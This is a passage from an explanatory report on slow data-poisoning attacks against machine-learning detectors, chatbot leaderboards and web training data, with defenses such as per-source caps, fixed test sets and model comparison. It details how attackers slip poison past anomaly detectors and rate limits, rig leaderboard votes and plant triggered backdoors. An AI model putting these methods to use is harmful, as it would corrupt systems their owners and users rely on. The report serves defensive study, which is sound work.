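| Three weeks | 5% more each week | 50% |

These figures are for the more effective of two kinds of chaff in the one-week tests. The attacker adjusted this kind to the traffic already passing through the site. Using more than four patterns didn't protect the detector.

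Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the three-week attack also ended with more chaff than the one-week attacks. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the increase in missed floods came from the slower pace. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that boiling-frog attacks needed much less chaff and took only moderately longer. A rate rule that allowed 10% growth over the previous week would typically not have caught the ramp.

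The team's defense replaced PCA with a more robust method. Ordinary PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and because variance depends on squared deviations, a few extreme measurements can change those directions substantially. Robust statistics limit the influence of extremes. For example, adding ten readings of 1,000 to ninety readings of 50 raises the average from 50 to 145 but leaves the median at 50.

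*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested this defense against poisoning. The robust detector did almost as well as the original on clean data and much better on poisoned data. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also reports that the robust detector raised far fewer false alarms than ordinary PCA after poisoning. But robust methods depend on most of the data being clean. If the attacker supplied 60 of those 100 readings, the median would be 1,000 too.

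### Network coordinates

In 2007, two research teams showed that simple false reports of a machine's position could disrupt network coordinate systems, which the file-sharing program Vuze used. They proposed filtering out reports that looked like outliers. The frog-boiling attack targeted this defense by having machines report false positions that shift slightly each time.

Frog-boiling evaded these filters and, in experiments, disrupted the systems more than earlier, cruder attacks had. The researchers concluded that outlier detection alone could not secure network coordinates.

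One reason is that these systems have no fixed point of reference. Only the distances between positions matter, so if the whole map drifts in one direction, every estimate stays correct. Honest measurements therefore don't reverse the drift. The attacker does damage by making some machines drift differently from others.

### Fifteen rounds against intrusion detectors

*BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested a "chronic poisoning" attack on intrusion detectors that classify network connections as normal or malicious. In each round, the attacker added items to the training data that the current model accepted as normal but that were close to its boundary with malicious items. Retraining on them moved the boundary toward the malicious side, so the next round's items could lie further in that direction.

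Li and colleagues ran 15 rounds with a poisoning ratio of 7% and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the average accuracy of four kinds of classifier on KDDCUP99, a standard collection of labeled network connections and one of their three datasets. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest margin it can find.

| Classifier | Before | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 15 |
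|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 93% | 61% | 43% | 37% |
| Logistic regression | 98% | 93% | 87% | 81% |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 98% | 93% | 88% | 73% |
| Support vector machine, polynomial boundary | 93% | 85% | 79% | 40% |

About 29% of the test items were normal, so a detector that accepted everything would have scored about that. Two of the classifiers ended not far above that score.

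Poison ended up as much more than 7% of the training data, because each round's poison stayed in the training set and the procedure added no new honest data. If every round added 7% of the 2,000 normal items in the original training set, poison made up about 24% of the data by the end. If every round added 7% of the whole training set as it grew, the final share was about 64%. The experiment therefore shows what happens when only the attacker contributes new data, whereas a live network would also have supplied honest connections in each round.

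An owner with a trusted, labeled test set would have noticed the attack early, because most of the classifiers had lost at least five percentage points of accuracy by the fifth round.

### Accuracy that stays normal until the last step

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack to get past that kind of test. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, for 20,000 steps of 100 images each. For the next 1,000 steps, the attacker slightly changed the images before the model learned from them. Accuracy stayed within its ordinary range and was 82.09% at the end. The model then learned from one more batch, and its accuracy fell to 27.66%.

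The last batch contained only clean images, and the damage came from the preparation. A model's internal settings can change in many ways without changing its accuracy, and the attacker used the 1,000 steps to move them to a point where learning from one particular batch would badly damage the model. Without this preparation, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

This experiment shows that steady accuracy doesn't prove that recent training data was clean. But the attacker needed unusual powers to see the model's current settings at every step, know which batch would come last, and alter all the images in between. The altered images made up about 5% of all the data the model had learned from, but 100% of what it learned from during the attack. The attacker also changed existing images without adding any, so a rule that counted arrivals would have flagged nothing.

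The failure was easy to see once it had happened. An owner who tests each new version before using it could reject the damaged model and keep the previous one. The attack is therefore most dangerous for systems that start using every update immediately.

### The frog that wouldn't boil

At least for a while, the main evidence against slow poisoning came from industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on recent sensor data.

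*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built in Singapore for security research. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. In a typical attack, a false reading makes a full tank look nearly empty, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows.

The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal readings reconstructs unusual ones poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. The detector learned only from readings that hadn't triggered an alarm, so the attacker had to approach the planned false reading in small steps.

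Kravchik and Shabtai tried ten attacks and could not hide any of them at full size. They then made the attacks smaller and hid four. One of those four needed no poison because the smaller attack was already below the alarm threshold. When they lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, on a scale where normal readings span 1, they could no longer hide that attack. For the other three, adding two related sensors to the model defeated the poisoning.

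Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that physics protects the detector. The level in a tank depends on how much water flows in and out, so a false level has to agree with the readings from sensors the attacker hasn't altered. Most of the attacks were also extreme. One set a level sensor to 1.814 when the highest value in the training data was 1. A model changed enough to accept that reading would have raised false alarms on normal data.

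### The frog boils after all

A year later, the same researchers and a colleague reached nearly the opposite result. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) tested seven SWaT attacks and hid all seven under at least some settings.

The table shows how many poisoned samples the simpler of the two methods needed for four of the attacks. Each sample is a stretch of false readings. The sequence length is the number of consecutive readings the detector examined together.

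| False reading of a tank's level | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to dangerously high | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Drops to dangerously low | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| Drops below the normal minimum* | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| Falls by 1 mm a second* | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |

*With the stricter threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2.

In 2021, the extra sensors that had defeated the poisoning in 2020 no longer stopped it. For two of the attacks, the detector used the same four signals in both studies. In 2020 the researchers couldn't hide even much smaller versions of these two attacks from the detector, but in 2021 they could hide both.

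The studies differed in several ways. The 2021 study left out three of the original ten attacks, including the two most extreme. It also replaced the recorded false readings, many of which lay far outside the normal range, with normal recordings altered in similar ways. Kravchik and colleagues did this because they didn't know what the sensors would have shown without the attacks. Retraining now started from the existing model and used the new poison together with only the latest part of the old data. The two studies don't show which change mattered most, but smaller departures from the normal range and retraining on less old data would probably both help the attacker.

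The 2021 study also found settings that made poisoning harder. Lowering the threshold forced the attacker to use more poison and eventually made the attack impossible. The team could lower it from the default of 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data. Longer sequences usually had a similar effect and reduced the detector's overall score by only 2% to 3%. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths worked better still. In a test on artificial signals, an attack that needed 8 poisoned samples against one detector and 5 against the other needed 62 against both together.

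None of these settings would stop an attacker with unlimited time. On the artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that enough poison could make the detector accept any attack within the range of values it could output. In many of these tests, though, the attacker needed several times as much poison as original training data. Over such a long attack, natural changes in the plant could spoil the poison, or an operator might notice it.

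### A plant that reacts

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) attacked a simulated chemical plant because recorded data doesn't change in response to an attack, as a working plant does. The simulated plant's controllers reacted to every false reading. The researchers aimed to make the plant shut down without an early warning.

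They hid all four attacks they designed, using 4 to 11 poisoned samples for each. In three cases the detector raised no alarms. In the fourth, alarms fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining ones came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

These attacks took a lot of preparation. A false reading made the controllers open or close valves, which changed other readings and could set off an alarm or shut down the plant too soon. The team had to train two models on many simulator runs, one to predict how the plant would react and another to predict when it would shut down. An attacker without an accurate simulator of the plant would find this much harder.

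The attacker also had to know the type of detector. When the team prepared poison for an autoencoder and used it against a different kind of neural network, the poison didn't hide the attack in any of the 70 configurations, which used artificial signals. It reduced the second detector's error by a similar amount, but not enough to bring it below that detector's threshold. Keeping a detector's design secret therefore gives its owner some protection, but the poison may still affect the detector.

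### Eleven detectors and one contaminated dataset

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues made a broader comparison using the same SWaT recordings. They trained 11 detectors on normal data, then again on contaminated data. In the most damaging version, they added randomly chosen readings from real attacks as if they were normal, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean data.

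The tests used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flags every item in the main test set would score about 0.22. The table gives each detector's score on clean data and its largest drop in any test.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean score | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
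| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate an item from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| PCA | What the main patterns leave unexplained | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error for one moment | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error for 30 moments in a row | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Nearest neighbors | Distance to the fifth-closest training item | 0.848 | 0.648 |

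The LSTM autoencoder had the best clean score of the 11 detectors, but 1% contamination halved that score to 0.440. An owner who chose a detector by its clean score would have picked one of the more fragile designs.

PCA was among the most stable detectors, although Rubinstein and colleagues had successfully poisoned it. The results are compatible because the two studies used different kinds of poison. The chaff on Abilene was meant to add variation in the one direction that would hide the later flood. Ozbek and colleagues didn't design their contamination to defeat any particular detector, and scattered attack readings have little effect on the main patterns in hundreds of thousands of normal ones. Their result shows that PCA tolerates untargeted contamination, but not that it resists an attacker who knows PCA is in use.

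The nearest-neighbor result probably overstates the danger. The researchers divided most of the data at random, so readings from the same attack, perhaps seconds apart, could appear in both the training and the test data. The detector learned from 50,000 sampled readings, so at 1% contamination it would have had about 500 attack readings, or roughly 14 for each of the 36 attacks. Many test readings could therefore have had five close matches among them, while readings from a new kind of attack would have had fewer.

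Ozbek and colleagues added all the contamination before training and set every alarm threshold with clean data. Their study therefore shows how much the type of model and the amount of poison matter, but it doesn't test slow injection.

### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in how the poison arrived, how much of the data the attacker controlled and whether the rule learned from what it accepted:

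| System | Schedule | Attacker's control | Did the rule learn from the poison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene traffic | Ramp over three weeks | One traffic route | Yes, every week |
| Network coordinates | Many small steps | Positions of malicious machines | Yes, continuously |
| Intrusion detectors | 15 rounds | All new data | Yes, every round |
| Image classifier | 1,000 steps, then one batch | All images during the attack | No, the accuracy test was separate |
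| Industrial plants, 2020–2022 | Small steps | One sensor | Yes, after each sample |
| SWaT, 2026 | All at once | 1% to 10% of added data | Yes, but with clean thresholds |

Much of the attacks' success came from how large a share of the data the attacker could influence. Kloft and Laskov's limit on how far poison can move an average depends on honest data pulling the average back, and most of these experiments had little honest data to do so. An attacker who controls a sensor supplies all of that sensor's readings. On Abilene the chaff was a small part of the traffic volume, but it could affect every measurement on the poisoned links for a whole week. These results are therefore little guide to what someone could achieve by contributing 1% of the reviews on a large website.

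Retraining the rule on accepted data helped the attacker most when the attack needed many steps. In the SWaT tests that took 30 or more samples, the later samples passed because the detector had already been retrained on the earlier ones. A copy of the detector frozen before the attack might have flagged them. But some attacks needed only one poisoned sample, which a frozen copy would also have missed because the sample had passed the original detector. A lower threshold would have been the better defense against those attacks. A frozen copy can also become outdated at this plant. Kravchik and colleagues cite research in which SWaT's normal behavior changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the older one became useless.

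Neither these experiments nor the CUSUM test on robot world models cleanly measured the effect of slow injection. That would require injecting the same total amount of poison quickly in one test and slowly in another, with the same detection rule applied to both. The industrial tests had to use small steps because the detector would have rejected a sudden jump. Ozbek and colleagues didn't need a gradual ramp because nothing checked the data before training.

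The tests also provide more evidence about anomaly rules than about rate rules. A sensor that reports once a second sends the same number of readings whether they are true or false, so counting readings cannot reveal false ones. The intrusion-detector attack, however, added new items in every round. If each round added 7% of a training set of about 6,500 items, the excess would be about 450 items. That is more than five standard deviations if items arrive independently, so a simple count might have caught the attack even though the detector accepted the added items.

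Most of these detectors are also small and old by current standards. One of the autoencoders had about 68,000 adjustable numbers, while language models have billions. The percentages come from those models and datasets and shouldn't be used to predict how a modern system would behave.

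## What has been seen in deployed systems?

Owners of deployed systems publish little about attempts to poison them, and less about whether the attempts worked. Google's account of the mass reporting aimed at Gmail's spam filter is one of the few an owner has published. Bursztein presented it at the RSA security conference in April 2018. *Leveraging AI to protect our users and the web* (Bursztein and Goodfellow, 2018), a post on Google's security blog, announced the talk.

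Bursztein pointed out at least four large attempts to get spam counted as "not spam", visible on a chart running from late November 2017 to early 2018, and added that Google regularly sees advanced spammer groups try this. The attempts stand out on the chart as bursts, so a rate rule could have caught them. But Bursztein doesn't say how they were detected, or whether the filter let more spam through afterwards. Google could have drawn the chart later, after identifying the accounts in some other way.

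Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of fast, coordinated input. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and other offensive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. The damage was publicly visible within hours, so nobody needed a rate rule to notice it. Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than people often assume, because some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told it to say, which requires no learning. In its public explanation, Microsoft didn't separate those posts from anything Tay had learned.

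### Reviews and ratings

Timing matters most on sites that collect short, simple contributions. A one-star rating contains almost nothing to inspect, so the site has to look at when it arrived, who sent it and what else that account has done. In 2017, according to Bursztein, a group of users from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on the CNN app in Google's and Apple's app stores to lower its ranking.

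A site can look for fake-review campaigns by counting reviews separately for each product. A burst is more suspicious if the average rating jumps at the same time and most of the reviewers have never reviewed anything else. Honest bursts also happen, such as after a sale or a bad software update. Even when the praise is fake, the burst doesn't show who bought it. Bursztein describes attackers who added fake likes to other people's legitimate content, to hide their tracks or to get those people punished.

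A burst detector's precision is the fraction of the reviews it flags that are fake, and its recall is the fraction of fake reviews that it flags. A site can estimate precision by investigating the flagged reviews, but recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on the fakes that nobody flagged. If the known fakes come from human judges who also look for bursts, a burst detector will have high recall on those fakes but may still miss most of the slow ones.

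Figures from platforms also count only the manipulation they catch. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day, which shows that vote manipulation is common but not how much of it Reddit misses.

### Votes on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site calculates each model's score from all the votes. Rigged votes can distort this ranking, but they poison a model only if a developer trains it on them, for example to teach it which answers people prefer.

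The leaderboard is still useful evidence about slow injection because researchers have estimated how many fake votes an attacker would need and what they would cost. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers on a simulation that used 1.67 million real votes. The attacker first works out which model wrote an answer, then votes for the target model whenever it appears. A simple classifier based on the words in the answer identified most models with more than 95% accuracy.

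| Change in the target's rank | Votes it already had | Fake votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The 696 votes are only 0.04% of all votes on the site but equal to 3.5% of the votes the target model already had, so counting votes separately for each model would make the attack easier to spot. The attacker needs about 65 prompts for each vote because the site picks from 129 models more or less at random, and each model appears in only about one comparison in 65.

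Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use the other 64 comparisons. The models' scores are all calculated together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank, for instance by lowering a close rival's score. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who voted only on the target raised it about 4 places on average, while one who used every comparison raised it about 10. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place.

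Neither study touched the live rankings, but *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes a test on the real site. In October 2024, the researchers sent it 100 automated prompts, got past its bot detection and submitted a vote. In early 2025, the site's maintainers stated that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This suggests that there had been no large, clumsy attacks, but the maintainers would also have had nothing to report if an attacker had been careful.

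#### What the defenses cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues break the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = (*N*/*m*) × price of an account + *N* × cost of an action + cost of the classifier.

Here *N* is the number of actions, such as prompts or votes, and *m* is the number the site allows per account. With no defenses, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attack costs about $440, the price of collecting answers to train the classifier. The site already had some defenses, including bot detection, so a real attack would have cost more.

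A rate limit raises the cost by lowering *m*. But if the limit applies per day, an attacker can wait instead of buying more accounts. Suppose the site allows each account ten prompts a day. An attacker who wants to send 45,000 prompts needs 4,500 accounts to finish in one day, but only 50 to finish in 90. The slower attack adds about eight fake votes a day.

Rejecting repeated prompts works better against a patient attacker, because waiting doesn't make the attack any cheaper. Each new prompt needs its own classifier, which costs about $2.20, so 45,000 prompts would cost about $99,000. But a company promoting its own model can avoid most of this expense by recording its model's answers or hiding a watermark in them.

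The two studies also tested rules for finding the fake votes:

- **Checking each voter's choices.** Huang and colleagues compared each user's votes with those of typical users. This exposed attackers who voted at random when the target wasn't involved, but not attackers who followed the public ranking in those comparisons. Publishing a slightly wrong ranking would trap the second group, at the price of a less accurate leaderboard.
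- **Looking for repetition.** Min and colleagues suspended users who gave the same response many times in a row. Even when the rule tolerated 100 repeats, it removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. Voting at random in those comparisons gets around it.
- **Discarding surprising votes.** Min and colleagues also threw out votes for a model that past results gave less than a 30% chance of winning. This reduced the best attack's gain from about 10 places to 6.

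Each rule produces false alarms. Huang and colleagues set their test to flag 1% of honest users, which would be almost 4,800 people if the site applied it to all 477,000 voters in the data. Discarding surprising votes causes more false alarms, because honest people often prefer the weaker model's answer. If a model wins 75% of its comparisons with another, the rule discards the other 25% of votes.

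The test of voters' choices also works only on accounts with enough votes to reveal a pattern. An attacker could keep every account below that number by spreading 696 votes over about 200 accounts, which would match the average of 3.5 votes per user in the data.

Another approach is to calculate how much rigging a result could survive. If one model leads another by 500 votes in their direct comparisons, an attacker needs 500 forged votes to erase the lead, or 250 if they can flip existing votes, because each flip narrows the gap by two. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) develops such guarantees and applies them to 1.8 million votes from the site. The guarantees depend on how many votes are forged, not how quickly, so slowing down doesn't help the attacker. But some leads are very small. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) finds that removing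 a few votes can change the top of the rankings on this leaderboard and on others for images, web design and search.

### Text planted on the web

Several groups now openly try to poison the text that AI companies collect from the web. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that began in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data, mostly computer code with errors, where the companies' crawlers (programs that download web pages) will find them. Another tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages and can feed them gibberish. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that its creator built it after Facebook's crawler had hit his site more than 30 million times. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit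 group about poisoning, also created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August.

None of these documented attempts has a documented effect on a trained model. Landymore notes that nobody knows how many sites will join Poison Fountain or how easily AI companies can filter out its data. Gibberish is among the easier kinds of poison to remove, and an endless maze puts so many pages on one site that a simple count of pages per site would find it.

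Propaganda is harder to filter because it reads like ordinary writing. In August 2026 a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports that defended Israel. It looked like an American think tank, but an advertising firm ran it and Israel paid for it, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports in nine days, 73 of them on just two days, with more than 560,000 words in total. It also found that all but one of the headlines opened with a question like those people type into chatbots.

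Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited the site's material, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). But a citation doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the text, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and can quote a page that didn't exist when their training ended.

How quickly a false claim appears in a chatbot's answers is a good clue to whether the model was trained on it or found it by searching. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship for tech reporters and put the story on a personal website. Chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is too soon for a newly trained model, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching, despite Schneier's title. AdNews reported that a search engine's AI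 summary included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which probably also came from a search. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that companies selling peptides have also spammed a Reddit forum to influence AI answers.

Text planted for search can later end up in training data. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?*, Anika Collier Navaroli argues that this is the greater danger, because the model then repeats the claim without a source a reader could check. This is a plausible prediction rather than a measurement. To test it, someone would have to turn off web search and compare models trained before and after the site appeared, using questions the site covers and similar ones it doesn't.

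It is also unclear whether 124 reports would be enough. They contain 560,000 words, or roughly 750,000 tokens. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, less than half that amount noticeably shifted a small model's preferences, although later fine-tuning removed most of the effect. That model was trained on about 28 billion tokens, and the largest models are trained on trillions. A site like this could have some influence if the effect depends on the amount of poison, but its influence would be negligible if the effect depends on the poison's share of the training data.

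A rate rule is also awkward to use on web text, because the text's arrival time depends on when the crawler visits. A crawler that first visits a site two years after it opened collects all the pages at once, whether the owner wrote them steadily or in a single week. The pages may carry dates, but the site's owner sets them.

### Why most known attacks are fast

Almost every attack described here was fast, large or public. Slow attacks may be rare, or they may rarely be noticed. We can't tell which from these cases, because they were found with methods that are much better at finding fast attacks.

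Suppose an owner knows of 18 bursts and one slow attack, and detects 90% of bursts. There were then about 20 bursts in all. The number of slow attacks depends on a detection rate that the owner doesn't know:

| Slow attacks the owner detects | Slow attacks that took place | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 33% |
| 1% | 100 | 83% |

All three rows produce the same record.

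Public disclosure, like rate rules, contributes to this bias. Poison Fountain's operators announced it, and some of what is known about Israel's contracts comes from filings with the US Department of Justice. Someone quietly adding a few items a week makes no such announcement or filing.

The size of a poisoning attack can make it easier to notice. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how researchers at Kaspersky, a security company, poisoned a copy of their own spam model so that it would quarantine all mail from one chosen company. They added spam with technical headers that imitated that company's. The simple version of the attack needed poison to make up about 5% of the training data. With 100 million training emails, that is more than 5 million messages, which the researchers thought their monitoring would probably notice. A version that used a date in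 the header as a trigger needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 messages.

If those 100 million emails arrived over a year, the simple attack would add about 13,700 a day to a stream of 274,000, which is 26 standard deviations if emails arrive independently. The trigger version would add about 270 a day, or half a standard deviation. An owner who watched only the daily total would discover the first attack but miss the second, and might conclude that attackers prefer crude methods. Testing the finished model wouldn't correct this impression, because when the researchers set the trigger to a date a year away, none of their tests before release showed anything wrong.

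There are reasons to expect more fast attacks than slow ones. A spammer whose mail is blocked today, for instance, loses money by waiting. The Hanover Institute published 73 reports in two days although it had no obvious need to hurry. Many attackers probably don't think about rate rules. But these reasons apply least to the attackers an owner should worry about most, those who know about the rules and can wait.

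An owner can get better evidence by inspecting a random sample of all the data, including data that raised no alarm. If *n* randomly chosen items include no poison, the owner can be 95% confident that the poison share is below about 3/*n*. If the mail provider with 10,000 reports a day finds no fraud in a sample of 1,000, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 30 reports a day are fraudulent. To lower that limit to one a day, it would need a clean sample of 30,000.

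Inspection works only if the inspector can recognize poison. A "not spam" vote on an obvious scam is easy to judge. Kaspersky's poisoned messages would be much harder to judge, because they were spam and were labeled as spam.

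## What limits slow poisoning when rate rules miss it?

An attacker who stays under every rate limit still has to get enough poison into the training data and change the model without the owner noticing. The owner can make this harder by capping how much each source contributes in total, and by checking new data and new models against a reference the attacker can't change.

### Capping each source's share

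A daily rate limit starts again every morning. A cap on a source's share of the training set covers everything from that source that is still in the set. If the cap is *c* items per account and the attacker has *m* accounts, the poison count can't exceed

*N* = *m* × *c*,

however long the attacker waits.

Suppose the mail provider trains its filter on the last 30 days of "not spam" reports and uses at most five from each account. An attacker who adds 400 fraudulent reports a day submits 12,000 over that period and would need 2,400 accounts to keep them all in the training data. Without the cap, 50 accounts sending eight reports a day would be enough. But an attacker who needs only 250 reports can stay within the cap using 50 accounts, so caps are much better at stopping attacks that need a large share of the data.

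Bursztein recommends such limits for IP addresses as well as users, and suggests decaying weights as an alternative to a hard cap. If an account's first report counts fully, its second counts half, its third a third, and so on, then 100 reports have a combined weight of about 5.2 and 1,000 have about 7.5. An attacker therefore gains far more by opening another account than by sending more reports from an old one.

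Caps also discard much of what honest, frequent contributors submit. If a careful user reports 60 messages a month, the cap of five excludes 55 of them. A cap on internet addresses also counts everyone in an office or university that shares one address as a single person.

### A test set the attacker can't reach

Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly before it is deployed. Slow injection can't change this test if the owner chooses and labels the examples independently of the incoming stream.

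The pass mark has to stay fixed too. Suppose the owner accepts each weekly model if its accuracy is no more than half a percentage point below the previous model's. An attacker could then lower the filter's accuracy by 0.4 points every week without failing the test, for a total of four points after ten weeks. If the owner instead required every model's accuracy to stay within one point of the original's, the third poisoned model would fail.

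A test set reveals damage only to the kinds of items it contains. If the poison affects one message in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none of the affected ones. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes attacks on a detector of malicious Android apps, each meant to get one chosen app accepted. Half of them succeeded, using 77 poisoned apps on average, or about 0.1% of the training data. The detector's overall score stayed at 99% of its previous value. An owner can add examples of likely targets to the test set, such as messages that imitate banks, but can't add examples of a backdoor trigger they don't know.

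Like frozen baselines, fixed tests become outdated. If a bank rewords its genuine emails, honest reports about the new wording may lower the filter's score on the old examples, and a strict test would then reject a model that had learned correctly. The owner can refresh the test set, but has to label the new examples independently, because taking them from users' reports would let the attacker poison the test set too.

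### Comparing each new model with an old one

An owner can also run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and count how often their answers differ. Bursztein suggests doing this without acting on the new model's answers, trying the new model on a fraction of the traffic, or running both on past data. Counting differences needs no labels, so the comparison can cover far more messages than a test set. But someone still has to examine the differences, because a model that has learned about a new kind of spam will also give different answers from the old one. Delaying a useful update because of these differences harms honest contributors.

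Slow poisoning can keep the difference between each model and the previous one small. If each weekly model changes its answer on 0.2% of messages and the changes accumulate, the filter could differ from its version from a year earlier on about 10% of messages. Comparing the filter with a much older model would expose this, but that model would go out of date, as a fixed test does.

A large change between models is also ambiguous, because it may come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch that is undoing the effect of earlier poison. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, separate these cases with a score calculated from two consecutive updates and designed to cancel the effect of everything before them. If the score rises well above its recent average, the owner discards both updates and returns to the model before them. This can remove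 a clean batch along with the poisoned one.

In an image-classification test with 10 poisoned batches out of 100, the score exposed all ten, even though the model's accuracy had stayed "deceptively stable". For a linear model, if *K* of *T* batches contain poison, the remaining error is provably at most proportional to *K*²/*T*. A fixed number of attacks therefore matters less as training continues, however strong each one is.

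Steady injection doesn't meet that condition, because the number of poisoned batches keeps growing. Hu and Duan prove that if an attacker poisons a constant fraction of batches and keeps pushing in one direction, no method that limits how far each update can move the model can guarantee that the error will fall to zero. The poison is then statistically indistinguishable from a real change in the data. Discarding suspicious batches doesn't help either if nearly every batch contains some poison, because the owner would have to discard almost everything.

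The damage from slow poisoning can be limited even when rate rules miss it. For Kloft and Laskov's moving average, the expected displacement stays below *v*/(1 − *v*) when a constant fraction *v* of the data is poisoned.

### Rejecting items that do harm

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tests each item before the model learns from it. Nelson and colleagues proposed it together with their attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes. They trained the filter on 20 messages, with and without the message being tested, and compared how well the two versions sorted 50 other messages. They repeated this with five random selections and rejected the message if it did significant harm on average. With so few training messages, a single one has a large enough effect to measure.

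In tests, RONI caught every email that contained a dictionary's worth of words and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly sorted good messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a limit between those two figures separated them perfectly. An attack email with a shorter word list would therefore pass if it did no more harm than ordinary spam, and the attacker could make up for its weaker effect by sending more.

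RONI couldn't identify emails meant to block one particular future message, because that message wasn't among the 50 in the test. The attacks on the Android malware detector had a similar advantage, and their designers also left out any poisoned app that did noticeable harm by itself. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* tested RONI on 97 successful attacks, and RONI reversed none of them. A modified version was given the identity of the malicious app that the detector had wrongly accepted, but it reversed only 15%. The poisoned apps had their effect in combination, so removing any one made little difference.

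RONI also takes a lot of computing, since the owner must retrain the model for every item. The same study estimated that RONI would need more than 50,000 training runs on an image classifier for each level of harm tested, and didn't attempt it. Clean items can also fail the test. A correctly labeled scam that closely imitates a bank's real emails may make a small filter more likely to flag the real ones, even though the full filter needs examples like it.

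Filters based on anomaly rules also have trouble with inconspicuous poison. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested several defenses against an attack on malware detectors that succeeded 92% of the time without a defense. The filters removed the most suspicious 5% of items in each class, but for most combinations of detector and defense, the success rate stayed close to the original. Such filtering also discards honest contributors' data. If poison made up 0.1% of a class, at least 98% of the items removed would be honest, even if the filter caught all the poison.

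### Earliness and duration

Attackers can often add accounts and items cheaply, but they can't easily add items to last year's data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore measure an attack by time instead of by the number of poisoned items. They give each item a birth date, the time when it became available for collection, and define two quantities:

earliness = end of data collection − first poisoned date + 1

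duration = last poisoned date − first poisoned date + 1.

If an owner collects data through December and an attacker poisons it from March through May, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three months. Honest items that the attacker removes also count as poisoned.

The approach assumes that attackers can't set birth dates directly. They can choose when to post an item, and they can block an honest upload and repost it later, which gives it a later date. But they can't give a new item a date from before the attack began.

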